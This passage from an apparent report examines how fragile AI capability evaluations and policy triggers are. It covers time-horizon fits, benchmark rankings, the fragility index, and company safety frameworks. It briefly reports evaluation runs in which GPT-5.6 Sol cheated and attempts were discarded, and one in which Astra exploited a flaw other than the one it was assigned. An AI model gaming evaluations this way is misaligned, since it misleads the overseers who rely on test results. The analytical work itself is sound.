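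Later work found that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice knowledge tests. Performance rose sharply once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy or by two continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on addition problems longer than any in training. At many model sizes, the results split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures, even under a continuous measure of error. As size increased, the probability of landing in the successful cluster mostly rose gradually. The researchers found similar clusters when they partly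 reset and retrained a small language model 80 times. Nobody has repeated this with full training runs of large models, which would be very expensive. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

A real jump in ability can make a yes-or-no flag more stable. If models cluster well below and well above the threshold, few fall in the uncertain band, and rerunning the test seldom changes the verdict. But the flag then gives little warning, and a second training run of the same size may produce a model in the other cluster. If the jump comes from the metric, a finer score can give earlier warning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score where possible and examining easy and hard tasks separately, because a fall on easy tasks can hide progress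 on hard ones.

### Verdicts that combine several tests

A policy may base one flag on several tests. Suppose it uses five tests, each with 200 items and a threshold of 20%, or 40 passes. One model passes 35, 30, 25, 20 and 15 items, so it needs 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 more passes to reach the thresholds. A stronger model passes 44, 49, 54, 59 and 64 items, and would have to lose the same numbers of passes to fall below them. The table shows how many of the 1,000 results someone would have to change to reverse the flag.

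| Flag goes up if the model crosses | To flag the weaker model | To clear the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| any threshold | 5 (0.5%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| at least three thresholds | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| all five thresholds | 75 (7.5%) | 5 (0.5%) |

An "any" flag is raised as soon as the test closest to its threshold crosses it, but is cleared only when every test that has crossed its threshold moves back. An "all" flag is raised only when every test has crossed its threshold, and is cleared as soon as one moves back.

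Sampling error follows the same pattern. If the five tests are independent, a model with a true pass rate of 15% on each gets a false "any" flag 16% of the time, compared with 3% on a single test. A model with a true pass rate of 25% on each misses an "all" flag 19% of the time, compared with 4% on a single test. Under a majority rule, each error occurs less than 0.1% of the time. If the tests are large and a model is exactly at the threshold on all five, it gets an "any" flag about 97% of the time and an "all" flag about 3% of the time. Jiang and Yang exclude a similar case from their theorem, in which a process is equally close to two limits, because the chance of approval then need not approach one half.

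The majority rule looks best in this comparison partly because of the assumption that errors are independent. If one judge grades all five tests and misreads the same kind of answer in each, the errors can occur together.

The threat model is a better guide to the choice. "Any" is right if each test covers a separate route to harm, as when an attacker can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of these routes succeeds as 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the success rates of the two. "All" is right if each test covers a step the attack requires. A majority rule fits neither case, because crossing three of five thresholds doesn't complete an attack that needs all five capabilities, and crossing one is enough if any route will do. A majority rule makes more sense when the five tests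 are repeated measurements of a single capability.

### Medicine's fragility index

Medical researchers face a similar problem with statistical significance. By convention, a trial's result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. In *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile*, Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues (2014) proposed the fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to lose that status.

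In one example, 1 of 100 patients on a drug has a heart attack, compared with 9 of 100 on a placebo, and the p-value is 0.02. One more heart attack in the drug group raises it to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1. In a second trial with 4,000 patients in each group, there are 200 heart attacks on the drug and 250 on the placebo. The p-value is also 0.02, but it would take about nine more heart attacks in the drug group to raise it above 0.05.

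The median index was 8 across 399 trials in five leading medical journals, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. In 53% of the trials that reported how many patients they lost track of, that number was larger than the index. One trial of magnesium after heart attacks had 2,316 patients and an index of 1, and a later trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit. Reviews of narrower fields found lower medians, with 3 in *The Fragility Index of Randomized Controlled Trials for Preterm Neonates*, 2 for head and neck cancer in *The fragility index*, and 1.5 for children's surgery in *Paediatric surgical trials, their fragility index, and why to avoid using it*.

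*Randomised Controlled Trials* (2022), an essay based on simulations, criticizes the index as merely a transformation of the p-value. The evidence for this claim is mixed. In Walsh and colleagues' sample, the median index was 3 for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and 26 for those below 0.001. The correlation between index and p-value was −0.86 in the trials on premature babies but only −0.37 in the cancer trials, where the index was more closely related to sample size. The two reviews appear to have used different kinds of correlation, which may explain part of the difference.

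Potter (2020), in *Dismantling the Fragility Index*, objects that the index penalises small trials for reaching the same significance with fewer events, and recommends sensitivity analyses instead. Dividing the index by the number of patients reverses the ranking in the example above, since one patient in 200 is 0.5% and nine in 8,000 are about 0.1%. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility measures for typical cases*, point out that this quotient is the sample breakdown point that Zhang defined for tests in 1996. The quotient is therefore the decision breakdown point of a significance verdict.

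Alexander and colleagues object instead that the patients whose outcomes have to change may be very unusual. In their example trial of 800 patients, seven changed outcomes would make the result significant, but all seven have to come from the 15 control patients who had an event, less than 2% of the participants. They propose using the smallest group size at which more than half of all possible groups contain enough patients to reverse the verdict. For the 200-item test with 35 passes, that number is 6, one more than the worst case of 5, because most items are failures that could become passes. If the model had passed 44 items, the worst case for clearing it would also be 5, but the typical number would be 21, because fewer than a quarter of the items are passes.

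The criticism that the index repeats the p-value also applies to a flag based on a plain average. With 200 items and a threshold of 20%, being five passes short always corresponds to a probability of 82%. The count adds more for combined verdicts, because it shows how much the verdict depends on the test closest to its threshold. It is also easy to compare with the number of doubtful results, as Walsh and colleagues compared the index with the number of patients lost to follow-up. If the testing software had crashed on eight of the 165 tasks the model failed, five successes among those eight would have raised the flag, and the 82% does not account for that possibility.

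## Fitted capability indices and model rankings

When a score is a plain average, it is easy to count how many results would have to change for a model's score to cross a threshold. This is harder when the score comes from a statistical model fitted to all the results at once, because the effect of changing one result then depends on the others.

Fitted scores are popular because they can combine tasks of very different difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast two of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale with no natural unit, while METR's time horizon uses a single collection of tasks and expresses ability in hours of human work.

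### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The version of the task suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people between one second and 30 hours, and each model typically attempts each task eight times.

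In the standard fit, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)],

where S is the model's observed success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. The tasks come in 79 families of similar tasks, and w is one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

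METR calculates 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each sample. The spread of the resulting horizons shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks the collection includes.

Extra attempts at the same tasks do little to narrow these intervals, because a model tends to get the same result each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of model-task pairs had all successes or all failures, compared with the about 60% expected if attempts were independent given a task's length.

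### Six estimates for one model

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon, about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the collection. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the collection has few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses.

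That month METR published a study of how its estimates change under other reasonable analyses. The table gives results for Opus 4.6. (The shared-slope figure follows from a noise-corrected estimate of 7h51m, which was 6% lower.)

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit to all tasks | 11h59m |
| Results on tasks under 15 minutes replaced with perfect ones | about 9h |
| One slope β shared by all AI models | a little over 8h |
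| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7h38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h11m |
| Private tasks only, with the same correction | 5h20m |

Every figure lies inside the 95% interval, though the last one barely does. But if a policy required action at eight hours, only half of these analyses would trigger it.

The private-only estimate leaves out 34 public tasks, in case a model has seen them in training. For most models this changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6 it cut the estimate by 40%, and METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that makes up about 2% of the collection. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of attempts on four of these tasks, compared with 0–50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The high scores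 may well be real, but the estimate still depended heavily on five tasks.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, or uses an expert's guess if there are no usable times. It estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of guesses are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are probably too high, for the same reason that the best of many elicitation scores is too high. To estimate the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation is unreliable, and METR says that correcting for the effect could lower the strongest models' horizons by anywhere from nothing to 60%. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

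METR also tried other curves in place of the logistic one, including some that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and some with no fixed shape. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two.

### Why better results lowered the horizon

In the second row of the table, METR replaced the model's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The score therefore violates monotonicity, the requirement that better performance never lowers a risk score.

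For example, suppose a model attempts only 4-minute and 4-hour tasks, many of each. The curve has two parameters, so it passes exactly through both success rates.

| Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 5.9 hours | 92 minutes |
| 90% | 60% | 10.1 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 40% | 2.9 hours | 55 minutes |
| 90% | 40% | 2.1 hours | 14 minutes |

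In the first two rows, the model completes more than half of even the longest tasks, so its horizon is longer than any task in the data. More failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it falls from 60% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths. The horizon therefore rises by 70% although the model has become worse. In the last two rows, the horizon lies between the two task lengths, and the same failures lower it, as they should.

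Failures on easy tasks have so much influence because the fit minimizes log loss, which is based on the logarithms of predicted probabilities. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the loss, about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower curve reduces that loss, so such failures flatten the fitted curve.

The influence function of logistic regression gives the general condition. Let d = ln h − ln t be a task's distance below the horizon, and let v = w × p × (1 − p) be its weight in determining the curve. If Σvd is positive, meaning that the informative tasks lie mostly below the horizon, a failure raises the estimated horizon whenever

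d > Σvd²/Σvd.

The further a task lies beyond this point, the more a failure on it raises the estimate. If the informative tasks are balanced around the horizon, Σvd is zero and a failure on any task lowers the estimate. This fits METR's finding that perfect short-task results substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the edge of the collection.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

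Sharing one slope among all AI models largely repairs the problem. With β fixed, the best h is the one that makes the predicted weighted number of successes equal the observed number:

Σ w × p = Σ w × S.

With a shared slope, an extra success on any task, easy or hard, raises the horizon. A model's results still affect the slope, but only slightly, because the other models' results dilute the effect. Sharing the slope doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. When METR predicted results on task families left out of the fit, the shared-slope version did best on both measures of error. The estimate still depends on a few tasks, though. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 30%, even with a shared slope.

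### Longer tasks and a more flexible curve

The other repair is to add harder tasks, so that the strongest models' horizons fall within the range of the tasks again. METR (2026) had already enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models narrowed, but by May the tasks were again too easy for the strongest models. METR then added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

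On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original collection. Exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

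Adding longer tasks constrains the curve at long task lengths. For any model that fails most of these tasks, failures on easy tasks should no longer raise the horizon. But long tasks are expensive to time, so more of their lengths must be estimated, and errors in these lengths now affect the models most relevant to a policy. The mix of tasks also matters more, since a collection with more judgement tasks would presumably give a lower horizon.

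Nguyen and Fithian questioned the curve itself. The standard fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. In their version,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − βθ, with θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

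Here α is the AI model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty, and β is the slope, which is the same for all AI models. The function f is a spline, a flexible smooth curve, which they required never to fall as tasks get longer. Repeated attempts at a task tend to have similar outcomes, so the fit gives a model's tenth attempt less weight than its first.

The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The new method predicted results on unseen task families better than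 a shared-slope logistic fit did, by all 12 measures used.

A flat stretch of f also makes the horizon unstable. The horizon is the task length at which f reaches the model's ability, so where f is nearly flat, a small change in ability moves the horizon a long way. If f were exactly flat, the horizon would jump across the whole stretch, much as a quantile jumps across a gap in the data. The ability α does not have this problem, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting it instead when the horizon seems unreliable. After rescaling, their fitted abilities matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996.

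For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates nearly match those from the simpler fits, so a better curve hardly changes the horizons that a policy would be based on today. They also warn that the line may not stay straight for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again at, say, several days of work, the horizon could jump when models reach that point, even if their ability rose steadily.

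### One model's horizon and the trend across models

METR's best-known result is that horizons have grown exponentially for years, a trend much more stable than the individual estimates. Cotra writes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, while Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the November update.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noisy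 task lengths lowered them.

The difference is partly arithmetic. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic plot moves up but keeps its slope, so the doubling time doesn't change. An error in a single horizon changes the slope, but the other models limit the effect. Suppose twelve models appear four months apart, each with twice the horizon of the one before. If the last estimate is double the true value, the fitted doubling time falls only from 4 months to about 3.9. If the line is fitted to just the last four models, it falls to 3.1, so claims about a recent acceleration are much more sensitive to a single error than claims about the long trend.

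Errors that grow with task length can bend the trend no matter how many models it includes. For example, ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which cannot be tested with the available data. Correcting for overestimated long tasks could also bend the trend, because the correction lowers the newest models' horizons most.

A stable slope also doesn't determine when models will cross a threshold. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, moves the crossing date by almost five months. Commitments also usually apply to a particular model, not to the trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 2.4 times that for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, while the trend through 2025 implied a rise of about a third. The interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to show how much of the excess was a real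 improvement.

### Rankings from votes

Under some policies, a developer's obligations may depend on how its model compares with those its competitors have already released. Comparisons avoid some problems of an absolute scale. If all AI models attempt the same tasks and share one slope, ranking them by time horizon gives the same order as ranking them by weighted success rate. Errors in the task lengths can then change every horizon without changing the order.

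A ranking can change abruptly even when the scores behind it vary smoothly. Two models swap places when their scores cross, and near that point a few results determine which one is ahead.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, measured this on platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The platform converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also ranks players in sports:

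P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the two models' scores. The researchers wanted to know the smallest share of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since 50,000 votes contain about 20 trillion different sets of three.

They used a shortcut called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. Each vote gets a weight, 1 if it stays and 0 if it is dropped, and D is the score gap between two models. If S is a set of votes, calculus gives an approximation for dropping all of them:

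change in D ≈ −Σ ∂D/∂wₙ, summed over the votes n in S.

Each term is the influence of one vote. The approximation adds these influences together, so the most damaging set of a given size consists of the votes with the largest influence, which can be found by sorting. The researchers then drop those votes, refit the scores exactly and check whether the order has reversed. To test a top five, they compare each model inside it with each model outside, starting with the closest pairs. This takes under three minutes on a laptop-class processor for about 50,000 votes.

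The exact refit ensures that every reported reversal is real. But the method can miss reversals, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile. In the terms used for triggers, the method gives an upper limit on the smallest share of votes whose removal reverses the verdict.

Dropping 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change the top-ranked model. The study also covered Search Arena, Webdev Arena and MT-bench, among others, and most were sensitive to the loss of a very small share of votes. MT-bench was notably more robust, probably because it uses expert voters and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes.

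Such a small share can matter only if the scores are very close. Suppose 100 models share 100,000 votes equally, so that each appears in 2,000. The second-placed model once lost to a weak model that it should beat 95% of the time. Dropping this upset raises its score by roughly

0.95/(2,000 × 0.2) ≈ 0.0024,

if p(1 − p) averages 0.2 over its matches and the other scores stay fixed. Three such votes raise it by about 0.007. That reverses the ranking only if the leader's predicted chance of winning a direct contest is below about 50.2%. The upsets have the largest influence for the same reason that failures on easy tasks do in the time horizon, because the fit considered them very unlikely.

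The finding therefore mostly shows that the leading models were practically tied, which a confidence interval for the gap would also show. Unlike an interval, the list of influential votes also identifies which votes decided first place. Huang and colleagues found that the two answers in each of these comparisons appeared similar in content, so the votes were probably close calls. The percentage also looks smaller than it should because most votes on a large platform involve neither of the two models. In the example, three votes are 0.003% of all votes but 0.15% of those involving any one model.

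### Rankings from averages over datasets

Most benchmark tables rank models by their average score over several datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, defines a breakdown point for such a ranking as the smallest share of datasets whose removal makes the leader lose first place. Computing it requires no approximation, because removing the datasets where the leader is furthest ahead always overturns the lead with the fewest removals.

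Suppose model A beats model B by 30 points on one dataset and loses by 2 points on each of nine others. A's average lead is 1.2 points, but removing the first dataset reverses it, so the breakdown point is 10%. A third model that beats B by 1.2 points on every dataset has the same average lead and keeps it as long as any dataset remains.

Oh examined ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, audio, tables and time series, and compared the top 20 models on each with one another. A comparison counted as fragile if the winner failed at least one of these tests:

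- it wins on more than 60% of the datasets;
- its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the leads;
- its breakdown point is above 20%.

More than half of the comparisons were fragile. A comparison counts as fragile if it fails any one test, so this share is higher than the share with a low breakdown point alone. If the leads follow a bell curve, the third test is a stricter version of the second, because the breakdown point then depends only on the average lead divided by its standard deviation. A ratio of 0.2 gives a breakdown point of about 10%, and a breakdown point of 20% requires a ratio of 0.35.

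The same calculation explains a surprising result from Oh. On MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, the share of fragile comparisons stayed about the same whether the average covered 7 subjects or all 57. Adding subjects reduces the sampling error of the average lead but doesn't change the ratio of the lead to its spread across subjects. With eight times as many subjects, reversing the order means removing about eight times as many, which is the same share of subjects.

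Fragility on MMLU was highest among the ten best models and declined as Oh included weaker ones. A ranking can therefore show quite reliably that a new model is well ahead of an old one, but it is least reliable for identifying the most capable model. If a policy depends only on whether a comparable model is already on the market, the score gap is more useful than the rank, because the gap changes little when two nearly equal models swap ranks.

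## What current policies and laws use as triggers

No major company policy or law on advanced AI uses a test score as the only trigger for an obligation. Developers describe their capability thresholds in words and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one, using test scores as part of the evidence. Laws mostly start from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can work out without testing the model. The table compares four such texts with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

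| Policy or law | What triggers an obligation | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability thresholds in words, evidence about competitors, dates for regular reports | Company judgment |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" capability levels in words | Company judgment, guided by test scores |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Added expected harm "at severe scale" | Company judgment |
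| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, then the developer's own risk tiers | A calculation, then company judgment |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A calculation, then company judgment |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | A calculation, then company judgment |

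OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is an example of a threshold defined in words. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is based on the harm that would result from a model's help. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's lower level, High, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

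Neither company gives a number for "many" or "severe". Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies before Anthropic's latest rewrite, and gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a numerical cutoff, such as 40 passes out of 200, no one can count how many results would have to change to reverse a verdict.

The laws also depend on these thresholds. Compute determines which models a law covers, but the developer must then write its own safety framework. The EU's code of practice asks for measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A law can therefore have a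 very stable test for which models it covers and still depend on a vague threshold in the developer's framework.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a given capability level, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

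Anthropic soon found it hard to name the tests in advance. In October 2024 it dropped its preset tests because they could miss new risks or be triggered by models well below the real threshold. It also dropped a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold because the science of evaluation could not support such a precise margin. Anthropic also missed its three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days, having used the time to improve elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months.

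From then on, Anthropic applied something close to the rule-out rule described earlier. In May 2025, as a precaution, it provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons and activated stricter safeguards.

By February 2026, the difficulty also affected the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so the report no longer depended on that determination.

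Two weeks later, Anthropic announced version 3.0 and said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example was a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

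This problem differs from the case of a model with 35 passes and a cutoff of 40. More test items would measure the pass rate more precisely, but Anthropic was unsure what a high pass rate meant for real danger. Because Anthropic erred on the side of caution, its verdict was very stable. Once a model passes nearly all the quick tests, regrading a few answers will not clear it, and stronger successors will get the same verdict. As a result, the verdict no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic also noticed that "we cannot rule it out" was enough to justify its own safeguards but was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act.

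Anthropic gave two more reasons for the rewrite: politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth while government action on AI safety had been slow, and the safeguards for higher capability levels might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The new policy adds that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Better tests would have addressed only the first problem, so they might not have saved the original commitments.

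### What replaced the old commitments

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It keeps capability thresholds but does not name the evaluations that would show a model has crossed one. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever its models score, and its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, the board and an independent trust must approve it too.

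Anthropic's firm commitments to delay development now also depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another applies if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. Each condition must hold for every competitor it covers, so doubt about one competitor is enough to release Anthropic from that commitment. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to pausing.

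A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if "effective" computing power normally grows ninefold per year, doubling the speed means fitting two years' growth into one, or roughly an 81-fold increase.

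Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold by this route if AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes.

The wording of the upper biology threshold caused a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, "many models already" provided the "significant help" that defined the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed it, although a literal reading would have led to the opposite verdict from the same test results. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold to describe a model that can stand in for scarce experts.

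Outside assessments are mixed. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's earlier policy the highest score of the twelve, but only 34%, against a median of 18%. They also found that companies had sometimes weakened commitments between versions without clear justification. Anterola and colleagues criticise the policy for having no cyber threshold. Earlier versions postponed setting one, and version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026. On the simulated 32-step network attack described earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs in the more recent of two evaluations, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's policy required no response to the stronger result, though the company could still act voluntarily.

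### Two verdicts on one OpenAI model

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and reached one verdict on biology and another on cybersecurity, using judgment at a different point in each assessment. For biology, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares four scores with "indicative thresholds" based on experts' performance. These tests concern the High level, at which a model could help novices create known biological or chemical threats.

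| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (108) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above their thresholds and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. One of the three, the tacit-knowledge result, depends on how refusals are counted. The scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound of 90%, and counting them as failures gives 63%, well below the threshold. SecureBio, an outside tester, excludes refused questions from its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The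 High classification might have been the same under any of these rules, because the other two results would still exceed their thresholds, but OpenAI does not state how many must.

The thresholds are unstable too. The 36.4% threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 experts' scores, so it lies near the third-highest score, and replacing one expert could shift it.

OpenAI used four newer tests to decide whether Astra reached the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short on all of them. It came fairly close on the test of predicting which variants of a virus shell would work, with a rank correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based most of them partly on the judgments of 14 outside experts it surveyed.

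In cybersecurity, the final step was a judgment. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That was enough for it to pause internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

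One score that OpenAI cited was 100% on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in a browser component. The test combines five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them achieves complete control. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on that test. OpenAI published no cutoff for either test.

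The more direct evidence came from expert-led trials. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

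Two confirmed break-ins are strong evidence that a model can defeat hardened software, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, especially given Irregular's result. The verdict therefore depended on how OpenAI read "many" and "hardened", and it chose the more cautious reading.

Evaluators can also use judgment to clear a model when a score is too uncertain to use. In June, METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. After METR discarded attempts in which the model had cheated, the model's estimated time horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this measurement robust, so it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

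### Training compute as a trigger

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold, or after learning that it will.

A common estimate of training compute for language models is

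compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

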